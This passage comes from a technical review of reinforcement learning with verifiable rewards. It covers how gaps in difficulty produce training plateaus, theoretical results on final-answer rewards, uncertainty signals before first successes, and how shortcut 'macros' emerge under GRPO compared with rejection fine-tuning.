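The trained model did not simply copy the openings, however. On one problem, more than half of the openings mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at the start of training about 90% of the model's continuations used it. As training went on, the model used this approach less often and turned more often to one based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of answers. The same shift appeared when the model had to solve the problem without an opening. When Setlur and colleagues replaced the opening with a different problem and its full solution, the model improved on both problems only if the same general strategy solved them.

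Amani and colleagues also tested natural-language problems, which they made by joining pairs of grade-school word problems into longer ones. Models with one and three billion parameters both scored 0.0% after ordinary reinforcement learning, but 8.5% and 49.2% with AdaBack. Imitating the written solutions before reinforcement learning gave 6.9% and 42.7%, so the adaptive schedule accounts for only a small part of the gain over zero. AdaBack gave no benefit where ordinary reinforcement learning quickly reached a near-perfect reward.

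## How gaps in difficulty produce plateaus

Easier problems can help a model with harder ones when both need the same procedure, as the star-graph mixtures showed. How much they help also depends on how much harder the next problems are. In *On the Learning Dynamics of RLVR at the Edge of Competence* (later retitled *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*), Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a simple transformer, widely spaced levels of difficulty produce a long plateau before each new level and then a quick rise, and that closer spacing makes the plateaus much shorter.

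### Applying known operations in order

The task is to start from a given state, apply L operations in order and write the final state. For example, the state might be five objects in the order ABCDE. Moving the first object to third place gives BCADE, and then moving the third object to the end gives BCDEA. The same two operations in the opposite order give BDAEC. The theory requires operations whose order matters, because otherwise a model could apply them in the wrong order and still finish in the right state.

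The model is a one-layer transformer that writes the state after each operation. Its attention mechanism, which sets how much weight each part of the prompt gets, has to find the operation that comes next. A small network then applies that operation to the current state. This network already works before training starts, and the model gets the right state almost every time when the prompt contains only one operation. Training does not change this network.

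Attention, by contrast, starts spread evenly over all L operations. Each operation and each line of the answer has a label, and a fixed rule that the model doesn't know pairs the operation labels with the line labels. Reinforcement learning only has to teach the model this rule. An answer earns 1 if the final state is right and 0 otherwise, with no credit for the states in between.

### Success as a power of the per-step margin

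The central quantity is a margin, Δ. It is the probability that the model writes the right next state, minus the probability that it writes any one particular unrelated state. A model that guesses blindly has a margin of 0, and a reliable one has a margin close to 1. If there are d possible states, the success rate J on a problem with L operations is approximately

$$J_L \approx \frac{1}{d} + \left(1-\frac{1}{d}\right)\Delta^L$$

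and the gradient that this problem contributes to the attention mechanism is proportional to

$$\Delta^L(1-\Delta)$$

The first formula follows from a simplified picture in which, at each step, the model either applies the right operation, with probability Δ, or jumps to a random state. All L steps go right with probability Δ^L. Even one random jump makes the final state random, whatever happens at the other steps, so it is then right with probability 1/d. The model can also make a less random mistake by applying an operation from elsewhere in the prompt. Huang and colleagues use Fourier analysis to show that such mistakes hardly change the result if they are rare enough.

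The second formula comes from comparing rewarded answers with answers in general, because the update makes a choice more likely if it is more common among the rewarded ones. In answers that earn their reward by getting every step right, each step is always right, compared with roughly Δ of the time in general, a difference of 1 − Δ. Such answers occur with probability Δ^L. Lucky answers also earn rewards, but their steps are no more accurate than usual, so they add only noise to the update.

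With many possible states, the 1/d term is negligible, and the formulas give the following values.

| Margin Δ | Success, L = 5 | Success, L = 35 | Gradient, L = 5 | Gradient, L = 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 0.04% | 0.066 | 0.00008 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 17% | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 70% | 0.0095 | 0.0070 |

When the margin Δ is 0.8, a five-step problem contributes about 800 times as much gradient as a 35-step problem. When Δ is 0.99, they contribute nearly the same amount. A problem with L steps contributes the most gradient when Δ is L/(L + 1), which is 0.83 for five steps and 0.97 for 35. Long problems therefore become useful for training only when the model has almost finished learning the short ones.

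### Smooth progress under an all-or-nothing score

Suppose the margin rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over 500 training steps. Success on five-step problems starts at 3% and climbs gradually throughout. Success on 35-step problems stays below 1% for the first 377 training steps, then reaches 50% at step 480 and 100% at step 500, even though the skill itself has not changed suddenly.

How steep the rise looks also depends on how the margin changes. If the per-step error halves at regular intervals instead, success rises from 1% to 50% in two to three halvings for both task lengths. The longer task then improves later than the shorter one, but it improves about as fast.

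A similar argument arose a few years earlier about model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported abilities that appeared abruptly once models were large enough. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of metric. In multi-digit arithmetic, for example, an exact-match score gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they scored such tasks by how many tokens needed changing to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly with size.

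The reply has problems too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that 2724, given as the answer to 4237 + 5487, is one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but off by 7,000. The 2022 paper had also tested three text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the metric explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have since found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in models' internal representations during single training runs.

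In RLVR, the score determines the model's updates, so the choice of score affects what the model learns. Rescoring a finished model, by contrast, changes only the reported results. While Δ^L is close to zero, the model learns almost nothing from the long problems, even if its margin could improve smoothly, so something other than training on those problems has to raise the margin.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to show that small gains in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. A model that gets 80% of its steps right has an even chance of completing about three in a row. At 95% it has an even chance of completing about 14, and at 99%, 69. The paper also finds that real language models don't have a constant accuracy per step on long tasks, and that they sometimes correct their mistakes, so Δ^L only roughly approximates their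 chance of completing a task.

### What the theorems say about length and gaps

Training on a single length works if the length is short enough. Huang and colleagues prove that for any length L from 2 to C_B, training on final answers alone brings the success rate close to 100% and concentrates attention on the right operations. The limit, C_B, is a constant that measures how strongly the pretrained network favours the right state when attention points to the right operation.

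When L is more than twice C_B, the model starts in a flat region, where its success rate is about 1/d, the rate of random guessing, and the gradient shrinks exponentially as L grows. This differs from the zero-reward barrier because some answers earn a reward. A group of rollouts can contain both successes and failures and so produce an update, but that update is almost pure noise. Someone who checked only for groups with identical scores would miss the problem.

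Supervised training on the correct intermediate states lets the model escape the flat region because it gets a separate correction for each step, starting from the correct previous state. It can then learn one step without getting all the others right in the same attempt.

The main theorems cover mixtures of lengths. The shortest length is C_B, each further length is R times the one before, and training draws from all of them equally often. Huang and colleagues call a length visible when its success rate reaches 1% and mastered when it reaches 99%. If R is large, meaning that it grows without limit as d grows, the plateau between mastering one length and seeing progress on the next lasts

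$$\tilde\Theta\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\,C_B-1}$$

training steps, where L_max is the longest length, η is the step size and the tilde hides logarithmic factors. The rise from 1% to 99% then takes at most about (L_max/η) times the new length. If R is instead a fixed number of at least 2, the plateau lasts at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{L_{\max}}{\eta}\right) d^{\,\frac{C_B R}{C_B+R}-1}$$

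With C_B at 5 and R at 2, the exponent of d falls from 4 to about 0.43. For 100 states, the last factor falls from 100 million to about 7. The theorems concern the limit of very many states, so these figures compare the leading terms and don't predict actual step counts. Closer spacing also means more levels, but their number grows only logarithmically with the longest length, so this adds far fewer steps than the shorter plateaus save.

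Even with large gaps, the time needed grows as a power of d, not exponentially. Under the theory's assumptions, the model eventually learns the longest problems.

### How solved problems keep improving the shared skill

During a plateau, the useful gradient comes from problems that the model already solves. At a margin Δ of 0.99, the model succeeds on 95% of five-step problems, so its reward on them can barely rise further. Training on them still increases the margin, because their gradient is proportional to Δ⁵(1 − Δ), which stays positive until Δ reaches 1. The model uses the same attention rule for problems of every length, so each increase also makes its steps on long problems more accurate.

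The table above uses the same margin for both lengths, which understates the gap between them. A 35-step prompt divides attention among more operations, so the same attention rule gives a lower margin on it. The next table follows one model through training, using the formulas for the pretrained network with 100 states and C_B at 5. The first column is the attention weight on the right operation divided by the weight on each wrong one.

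| Attention ratio | Wrong steps on five-step problems | Success on 35-step problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in 6 | 1% (chance) |
| 4 | 1 in 600 | 1% (chance) |
| 14 | 1 in 550,000 | 2% |
| 20 | 1 in 2 million | 45% |
| 30 | 1 in 6.5 million | 92% |

At a ratio of 4, the model solves over 99% of five-step problems but has made no visible progress on the long ones. That progress begins only when the ratio reaches about 14. The plateau is so long because the error rate on five-step problems falls about 900-fold between those two ratios, and the gradient from them falls with it. Once 35-step problems start to contribute a gradient of their own, the success rate on them rises from 2% to 92% with only about one more doubling of the ratio.

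Adding 15-step problems closes the gap through what Huang and colleagues call a relay. At a ratio of 6, the model already solves about 17% of these problems. At a ratio of 14, when the 35-step problems are about to become learnable, the model still gets about one step in 860 wrong, and the gradient from the 15-step problems is more than 600 times as strong as the gradient from five-step problems.

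The theory assumes exact average gradients, which real training doesn't have. If one step in 550,000 is wrong, only about one five-step answer in 110,000 fails. GRPO gets no signal from a group in which every answer is correct, so in practice the shared skill could stop improving long before the model starts to solve the harder problems.

### Tests on number sequences and multiplication

Huang and colleagues first tested the theory on a small model much like the one in their proofs. They used additions modulo 96 as the operations, and they trained the single-step network in advance and froze it. Unlike the operations in the theory, additions can be done in any order, which allows shortcuts, but they consider these minor for problems of five steps or more.

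When trained on one length at a time, the model learned five-step problems almost perfectly, but its reward on 15-step and 45-step problems stayed nearly flat. On these longer problems, its attention stopped improving before it reliably picked out the right operations. In a mixture of 5, 15 and 45 steps, where each length is three times the last, the model progressed from one length to the next with short plateaus. In a mixture of 5 and 35 steps, success on the 35-step problems stayed near zero, although they made up half of the training data. The model made progress on the 45-step problems in the other mixture even though they were longer and made up only a third of the data.

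The second test trained two ordinary language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, to multiply two N-digit numbers, with a reward only for an exactly correct product. Each run lasted 1,000 steps of GRPO with groups of eight responses.

When trained on numbers of a single length, the smaller model passed 90% within 100 steps for three and four digits but stayed at zero throughout for five. The larger model learned to multiply four-, five- and six-digit numbers, and its skill carried over to numbers of up to nine digits. A random guess at a long product is almost never right, so the failure on five digits is probably closer to the plain zero-reward barrier than to the noisy updates from lucky guesses that the theory describes.

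| Model | Digit lengths with small gaps | Digit lengths with large gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

When the gaps in difficulty were small, the success rate on each harder digit length began to rise soon after the rate on the next easier one had improved substantially, and the rate on the hardest became non-trivial. When the gaps were large, the success rate on the second-easiest length plateaued for a long time, and the rate on the hardest stayed at zero for the whole run.

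The smaller model gives the cleaner comparison because its hardest problems have nine digits in both mixtures. For the larger model, the hardest problems have 10 digits in one mixture and 18 in the other, so the gap isn't the only difference. Multiplying two 18-digit numbers by hand takes 324 single-digit products, and the model may have run out of tokens, since it had at most 8,192 for each answer.

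Digit length is also an imperfect substitute for L. Going from 3 to 6 digits multiplies the number of single-digit products by 4, and going from 6 to 9 multiplies it by 2.25. The second factor is no larger than those in the larger model's small-gap mixture, which are about 2.3 and 2.8. The theory doesn't give a ratio at which plateaus should begin, because it covers only a ratio that stays fixed and one that grows without limit.

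These experiments support the predicted plateau better than the predicted jump. The hardest level stayed at zero in the large-gap runs, which ended before they could show whether a rapid rise would follow. Much longer runs would test this more directly. Recording the accuracy of individual steps during the plateau would also help, since the theory predicts that this accuracy keeps improving while the reward for the hardest problems stays flat.

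Huang and colleagues cite the Manufactoria jump as an example of the pattern they explain, but it fits only partly. During the HAS plateau, the model trained on a single puzzle family, so it had no easier, already mastered level on which to keep improving the shared skill, unless some HAS puzzles were much easier than others. The idea of success as a product may still apply, because a HAS program passes only if all its routes are right. The partial-credit warm-up could therefore have made individual routes more reliable well before the full-pass rate visibly rose.

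### Other proofs about final-answer rewards

Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that success-only training needs short examples, and their proof also shows how training time grows with chain length. Their model is given two chains of n connected points and a starting point, and has to find the end of the chain containing that point. If a fixed share of the training problems start near the end, the model learns to move forward reliably in a time that grows as a power of n. If every problem starts far from the end, its behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time that grows exponentially with n.

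Their first theorem allows a very wide gap, where some problems take only a few steps and the rest take a fixed fraction of the whole chain. This is consistent with the results of Huang and colleagues, whose large-gap plateaus also end in time polynomial in the problem's size. In both theories, a model trained only on long problems starts with almost no useful gradient, but only Huang and colleagues show that a wider gap slows learning.

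Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on systems of arithmetic equations and tested it on problems of complexity 15. Accuracy was 52.9% after training only on complexity 15, 96.2% after training on complexities 1 to 15, and 91.6% after training on 1 to 10, which excluded the tested level. Training only on very easy problems was not enough. The model trained only on complexity 15 still solved more than half of the problems, a much milder failure than the theorem for long chains would suggest.

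*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) studies a simplified language model without assuming that solving short problems teaches the steps of longer ones. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of answers the trainer has to check grows in proportion to 1/α. For an answer of N tokens on which the base model does no better than random choice, that number can grow exponentially with N. Checking the answer after every token removes the exponential growth, much as supervising intermediate states does in the theory of Huang and colleagues. The exponential growth is a worst case, so it does not rule out more efficient learning when one rule works for problems of every length.

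Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, give a condition for a single step. Their model already has a set of skills and has to choose the right one at each point. For each choice, they divide the success rate when the model makes that choice by the success rate when it doesn't. If the ratio is above 1, training reinforces the choice, and if it is below 1, training suppresses it. When the right choice has a clear advantage at every step, the number of updates grows only with the square of the number of steps. (They sample until every prompt has a correct answer, so this count leaves out the cost of finding the successes.)

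The advantage can be very small. In one example, the model has to compute the parity of a hidden selection of bits, and any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time. Choosing correctly whether to include one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. With 20 bits, the right choice multiplies the success rate by only about 1 + 1/524,288 compared with the wrong one.

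A poor base model can also settle on a wrong procedure. In another example, the prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model writes two more digits. Writing 1, 1 always earns the reward, while 2, 2 earns it only when the prompt is 1. Suppose the model writes 1 with probability p at each position. It then succeeds with probability p after a first 1, and with probability (1 − p)/2 after a first 2. Starting with 1 is more likely to succeed only if p is above one third. Below that, training drives the model towards always writing 2, and the reward stays at 50%. Unlike Huang and colleagues' plateaus, this one would not end with more training.

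*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) is more pessimistic. It treats RLVR as changing the probabilities of a fixed set of solution strategies, and proves that, with one exception, any update that raises pass@1 lowers pass@k below the base model's for some k. What this means for long problems depends on what counts as a strategy. If each complete 35-step solution is a strategy, the base model almost never uses the right one. But if the strategy is to find the next operation and apply it, the base model already has a weak form of it, which training on short problems can strengthen.

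### Steps the model does not yet have

Huang and colleagues assume that the model can already apply every operation and that harder problems differ from easier ones only in length. They acknowledge that real problems can also need rarer skills or appear in unfamiliar contexts, and that their analysis leaves out planning and search. If a long problem needs an operation that the model can't perform, the model's success rate on that problem stays near chance however accurate the other steps become. The model can't learn the operation from shorter problems that don't use it, however closely spaced the difficulty levels are.

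Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, give a small example in which a model learns the operation as well. Their task is nearly the same. The model must combine a sequence of symbols, one at a time, using a fixed multiplication table. They first study policies that are lookup tables, with a separate table for each step. For the simplest of these, they prove that any starting point can be turned into a perfect policy by changing one entry at a time, without ever lowering the reward. Training therefore can't get trapped at a poor solution that every small change would make worse.

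Ordinary training still often failed on these tables. Large regions have exactly the same reward, so there is no gradient to follow, and noisy gradient estimates make learning harder when training uses samples. This partly agrees with Huang and colleagues, who also attribute the failures to flatness and noise, but Rubin and Ringel found a different remedy. Randomly resetting some table entries often helped, and a strong entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the model's choices varied, helped on some tasks.

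Rubin and Ringel then trained a small transformer from scratch, with rewards only for the final symbol and a curriculum of increasing lengths. At length two, the answer is a single application of the operation, so the reward depends directly on the new step. With an entropy bonus of up to 0.1, no run got reliably beyond length two. At 0.3, five of eight runs on addition modulo 5, and three of eight on a less regular table, passed 95% accuracy at length eight, and some of them continued to lengths of 18 or 20. That bonus is ten to a hundred times the usual size, and they expect it would damage a pretrained model.

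## What changes in the model before and during the jump

A reward curve shows only how often the model succeeds. According to the theory of difficulty gaps, the model should improve in other ways before its success rate rises. In Huang and colleagues' transformer, for example, attention keeps sharpening while the model still makes no progress on the longest problems. To check such predictions, researchers have to examine the network's internals, its uncertainty while it writes, or the individual steps of its answers.

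### Hidden progress in supervised grokking

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used two measures to detect hidden progress in a small transformer learning addition modulo 113. The finished network relied on five rotation frequencies. At earlier checkpoints, the researchers measured how well the network did when they kept only those frequencies in its output, and how much worse it did on its training examples when they deleted those frequencies.

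Both measures changed steadily from about epoch 1,400 to epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism, then apply them to earlier stages of training. The measures can explain a jump after it happens, but Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when it would come.

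*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (Swaroop, 2026) found usable structure even earlier. In a one-hidden-layer network trained on addition modulo 97, most neurons' weights form waves. Swaroop measured the frequencies and phases of these waves in a network that had only just memorised its training examples, then rebuilt the network using perfect waves with the same frequencies and phases. The rebuilt network got 85% of unseen sums right, while the original got none. Random weights rebuilt in the same way scored about 1%, so the rebuilding alone doesn't explain the 85%, although it supplies the general shape of the solution.

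Swaroop also trained networks on data with 30% wrong labels. These networks never generalised, reaching only 0.4% accuracy on unseen sums, but their rebuilt versions reached 96%. A network can therefore contain most of a solution even if its accuracy never jumps.

### Following single prompts from unsolved to solved

There is no comparable description of how a four-billion-parameter model writes a Manufactoria program. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, therefore looked for a signal that doesn't depend on knowing the mechanism. They followed individual prompts and recorded when each one was first solved. Let q_t(x) be 1 if at least one attempt at prompt x succeeds at step t, and 0 otherwise. A negative-to-positive transition happens when

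$$q_{t-1}(x) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q_t(x) = 1$$

and the time to first positive is the earliest step t at which q_t(x) is 1. If the model never solves the prompt, the time is infinite.

Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the same 1,024 prompts for ten steps, sampling eight answers per prompt. They then compared the model's failed answers on prompts it soon solved with its failed answers on prompts it didn't. All of these answers received the same reward, but the model's uncertainty differed between the two groups.

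The measure of uncertainty is the effective number of choices for each token, which is 1 when the model is certain of the next token and 2 when it splits the probability equally between two. Each answer's ratio is the average over the first 20% of its tokens divided by the average over the whole answer. Failed answers to prompts the model would soon solve tended to have higher ratios than failed answers to other prompts, where the model settled sooner on one way of continuing. Later in the answers, uncertainty was similar in the two groups.

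Zhu and colleagues tested whether the ratio also predicts how well a whole batch will do. They restarted training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling of answers.

| | First replay | Second replay |
|---|---|---|
| Average early-uncertainty ratio before a first success | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Training prompts that became solved | 120 | 118 |
| Training prompts that became unsolved | 116 | 103 |
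| Average time to first positive, in steps | 1.213 | 1.225 |

They call the first replay the good one because more prompts went from unsolved to solved and the first successes came slightly earlier. But these differences are tiny, and the second replay had the larger net gain, with 15 prompts compared to 4 in the first.

The near-balance between prompts gained and lost suggests that many of these transitions were due to chance. Zhu and colleagues made 64 attempts per prompt at each evaluation. A prompt with a constant 1% success rate has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts. Even without learning, it would therefore go from unsolved to solved between two evaluations about 25% of the time, and from solved to unsolved equally often. The transitions also came within the first few steps of training, so they are weak evidence about a plateau that lasts hundreds of steps.

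The early uncertainty signal could still help distinguish a prompt with a 1% success rate from a hopeless one, which eight failed attempts can't do. It helped a little in a test on programming problems with a 4-billion-parameter model. In pairs of failed problems where the model solved only one at the next step, that problem had the higher ratio about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Zhu and colleagues measured the first half of each answer in this test because they had found that it separated the groups better than the first 10% or 20%.

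### Steering with failed answers

Zhu and colleagues used the signal to build a training method called NAPO, which differs from GRPO only in groups where every answer fails. In those groups, NAPO assigns an advantage of −1 to the answer with the highest early-uncertainty ratio, 0 to the answer with the lowest, and values in between to the rest.

It may seem odd to penalise the most promising failures hardest. The reasoning is that an update can redirect the model only where it is undecided. For a single token, the average squared size of the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is

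$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

where the p_k are the probabilities of the possible tokens. With two equally likely tokens, this is 0.5. With probabilities of 99% and 1%, it is about 0.02, so a penalty changes very little. Penalising an answer that the model was unsure about moves more probability to the alternatives, but nothing in the penalty indicates which alternative is right. The supporting proof likewise chooses the weights that best reduce the probability of the failed answers, not those that best raise the probability of a correct one.

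The table compares NAPO with ordinary GRPO on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Problems | Untrained, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 | NAPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@1 | NAPO, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% | 28.3% | 29.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 13.5% | 12.2% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% | 13.4% | 13.5% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 73.5% | 71.4% |

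Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gains of 10 and 6.6 percentage points at pass@256 amount to three and two problems. Zhu and colleagues re-evaluated fixed checkpoints several times in one comparison but acknowledge that this can't replace repeated training runs. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, NAPO did better than GRPO on AIME 2024 at pass@256 but worse on AIME 2025.

They also tried giving every failed answer the same small penalty of −0.1. NAPO scored 53% at pass@8 on AIME 2024, 27 points above this control. The control therefore scored roughly 26%, below the untrained model's 34%, so much of the gap comes from the damage that uniform penalties did rather than from ranking the failures. NAPO's gain over ordinary GRPO was under five points.

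### A task in which every step can be checked

Uncertainty can be a sign that a success is near, but it doesn't show what the model has learned to do. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a task in which a program can classify every step the model writes. The task has 20 letters and a set of rewriting rules. An expansion replaces a letter with a longer string, and a contraction turns that string back into the letter. Each of these strings belongs to only one letter, so each contraction has only one correct result.

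They trained a small transformer from scratch on random chains of expansions and contractions, each applying one rule. For reinforcement learning, they took a single letter, expanded it repeatedly and asked the model to work back from the resulting word. One of their examples starts from the letter t and ends with the word jaocniqgda. A solution that applies one rule at a time takes five lines:

```
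jaocniqgda -> ciqgda   (jaocn becomes c)
ciqgda     -> csgda    (iq becomes s)
csgda      -> csja     (gd becomes j)
csja       -> ka       (csj becomes k)
ka         -> t        (ka becomes t)
```

The reward is 1 if the answer ends with the right letter, every line has the right format, and each line starts where the previous one stopped. Otherwise it is 0. The reward does not depend on whether the steps follow the rules, so an answer that reaches the right letter through an invalid step can still earn full reward.

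The limit of 256 tokens per answer makes the problems hard. A solution that applies one rule at a time fits within the limit at Difficulty 1, but is one contraction too long at Difficulty 2, two too long at Difficulty 3, and so on. The table shows how many of the 16 held-out problems at each level the model solved before reinforcement learning.

| Attempts per problem | Difficulty 1 | Difficulty 2 | Difficulty 3 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 5 |
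|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 256 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At each of the two hardest levels, the model failed all 16,384 attempts, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary solutions don't fit at Difficulties 2 and 3, so the few successes there must have included a shortcut, valid or not. The base model was therefore already writing occasional shortcuts.

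After training with GRPO, the model could solve problems at Difficulties 4 and 5 within 16 attempts, although the training data stopped at Difficulty 3. The run started with some reward because 60% of the training problems were at Difficulty 1, where the base model often succeeded. Another 20% were at Difficulty 2 and 20% at Difficulty 3. The experiment therefore shows what a model can build from early successes on easier problems, but it doesn't explain how a model gets its first success.

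### From single rules to shortcuts

Abdulsalam and colleagues sorted every contraction the model wrote into four types.

| Type | What the step does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | applies one rule | iq → s |
| Macro | combines contractions that build on one another | ciqgd → k |
| Parallel | combines independent contractions | iqgd → sj |
| Spurious | has no valid derivation | iqg → k |

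The macro in the table combines three steps of the solution above. Contracting iq to s turns ciqgd into csgd, contracting gd to j gives csj, and csj contracts to k. A model that writes ciqgd → k in one line gets from jaocniqgda to t in three lines instead of five. The base model's training data included each of these contractions but no line that combined them.

Early in reinforcement learning, successful answers consisted mostly of primitive contractions, and the model got better at using them. Macros started to become more common around iteration 5,000 and outnumbered primitive contractions by about iteration 12,500. Parallel contractions appeared later and increased steadily. Each macro does the work of at least two primitive steps, so when the two counts were equal, macros already accounted for at least two thirds of the combined work.

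The number of new macros per checkpoint peaked around iteration 10,000, and by the end of training, most macros in the model's answers had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. During training, the model could pick only from its five most probable tokens at each position, so every shortcut it discovered consisted of tokens it already ranked fairly high, even if the whole sequence was very unlikely.

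This change was delayed, but it was more gradual than the jump on HAS. Macros took about 7,500 iterations to go from their first rise to outnumbering primitive steps, though the curves average three runs, which can smooth out sudden changes in individual runs. The gains on the hardest problems also came late, as expected if the model needed macros to fit its solutions within the limit.

### Why imitating successes stalled

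Abdulsalam and colleagues ran the same experiment with rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate its own successful answers. This method improved faster than GRPO at first, then levelled off while GRPO kept improving. The difference was greatest on the hardest problems.

Like the GRPO model, the model trained by rejection fine-tuning wrote many steps that went beyond single rules, including some valid macros, so more exploration doesn't explain GRPO's advantage. With rejection fine-tuning, a large share of these steps were spurious throughout training, while with GRPO, spurious steps remained rare and a growing share of the shortcuts were valid.

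The explanation that Abdulsalam and colleagues propose starts from GRPO's advantages. Take any pattern that can appear in an answer, such as a particular shortcut. In a group of G answers with n successes, suppose k₊ of the successes and k₋ of the failures contain it. Adding up the advantages of all the answers that contain the pattern gives

$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\left(\frac{k_+}{n}-\frac{k_-}{G-n}\right)$$

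The total is positive if the pattern is more common among successes than among failures, and negative if it is less common. Their groups had four answers each, and the example below uses a group with two successes and two failures.

| Pattern | Successes containing it | Failures containing it | Total advantage under GRPO | Rejection fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid macro | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | +2 | copies it twice |
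| Harmless invalid step | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 | copies it once |
| Harmful invalid step | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | −1 | copies it once |

Rejection fine-tuning discards failed answers, so it trains the model to imitate any invalid steps in the successful ones. GRPO also uses the failed answers, penalizing any step that appears in them, even if that step also appears in a successful answer.

This argument depends on small samples. Abdulsalam and colleagues prove that with unlimited samples and very small updates, the two methods push the model in the same direction on any given prompt. Imitating a step as often as the model already writes it changes nothing on average, so imitation would also strengthen only the steps that are more common in successes than in the model's answers overall. With four answers per prompt, though, there may be only one or two successes to imitate, and the model copies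 whatever they happen to contain. If this explains the stall, sampling more answers per prompt should narrow the gap between the methods.

Neither method protects against an invalid step that reliably leads to the right letter. Such a step would be more common among successes, so GRPO would reinforce it as well.

### What earlier training had to supply

The macros also depended on how the model had practised contractions before reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam and colleagues first trained it on random chains in which contractions had a weight ρ relative to expansions. When three expansions and one contraction are possible, the contraction has a 1 in 4 chance at ρ = 1 and a 4 in 7 chance at ρ = 4, the value in the main experiment. A higher ρ makes contractions more frequent and more likely to follow one another.

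Models that started from a low weight never reliably developed macros or parallel contractions. To test whether frequency or order mattered, the researchers made another dataset with about as many contractions as at ρ = 2 but fewer of them in a row. Reinforcement learning after training on this dataset went much as it did at ρ = 1. The benefit at ρ = 2 therefore came from seeing contractions follow one another, as they do in a solution, even though the chains weren't solutions to anything.

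### Boolean circuits in a pretrained model

In the rewriting task, each macro is a fixed string, so the model could have memorised a list of useful ones. Abdulsalam and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the pretrained language model Qwen3-4B had to simplify logic circuits.

A circuit might define g₁ as B ⊕ B and g₂ as A ⊕ g₁, where ⊕ (exclusive or) is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. B ⊕ B is always false, so g₁ is false and g₂ equals A. A primitive solution takes two steps to show this, while a macro goes straight from A ⊕ (B ⊕ B) to A. Variable names changed from problem to problem, and arbitrary tokens stood for the gates, so the model couldn't recognise them by name.

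The model first learned from examples to eliminate one gate at a time. The examples contained none of the macros the researchers later analysed. GRPO then rewarded correct final answers of up to 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose primitive solutions fitted within the limit, but rarely solved circuits with longer primitive solutions, even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, with 16 attempts, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 circuits at the four harder levels. Each of these successful solutions used at least one valid macro and contained no invalid steps.

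| Macro (X and Y can be any expression) | Needed during GRPO training | Correct uses on new circuits |
|---|---|---|
| X ⊕ (Y ⊕ Y) → X | yes | 20 of 20 |
| X and (Y ⊕ not Y) → X | yes | 22 of 22 |
| X or (Y ⊕ Y) → X | no | 7 of 9 |
| (X and Y) or X → X | no | 0 of 11 |

The first two rows show that the model had learned operations rather than strings, because the circuits had different variables each time. The third macro is only slightly new, since it contains the same always-false expression as the first inside a different gate. The model never used the fourth, absorption, which works on another principle. Absorption is a standard law of Boolean algebra that probably appeared many times in pretraining data, so the model's failure to use it suggests that GRPO was not simply bringing out textbook knowledge.

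Before GRPO, the model could already eliminate gates one at a time, and it might have solved many of the longer circuits that way with a higher token limit. During training, it learned to do the same work in fewer lines. The HAS puzzles are different because the base model's printed program fit within the limit but was wrong.

Abdulsalam and colleagues analysed the model's outputs, not its internals. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined the internal representations of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on a game. The largest changes were in the middle layers, where training improved features that were already accessible and did not produce new higher-level abstractions. This result doesn't conflict with the macros, because the task and model are different, but it suggests that new behaviour need not come from new internal mechanisms.

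### How far a single run can mislead

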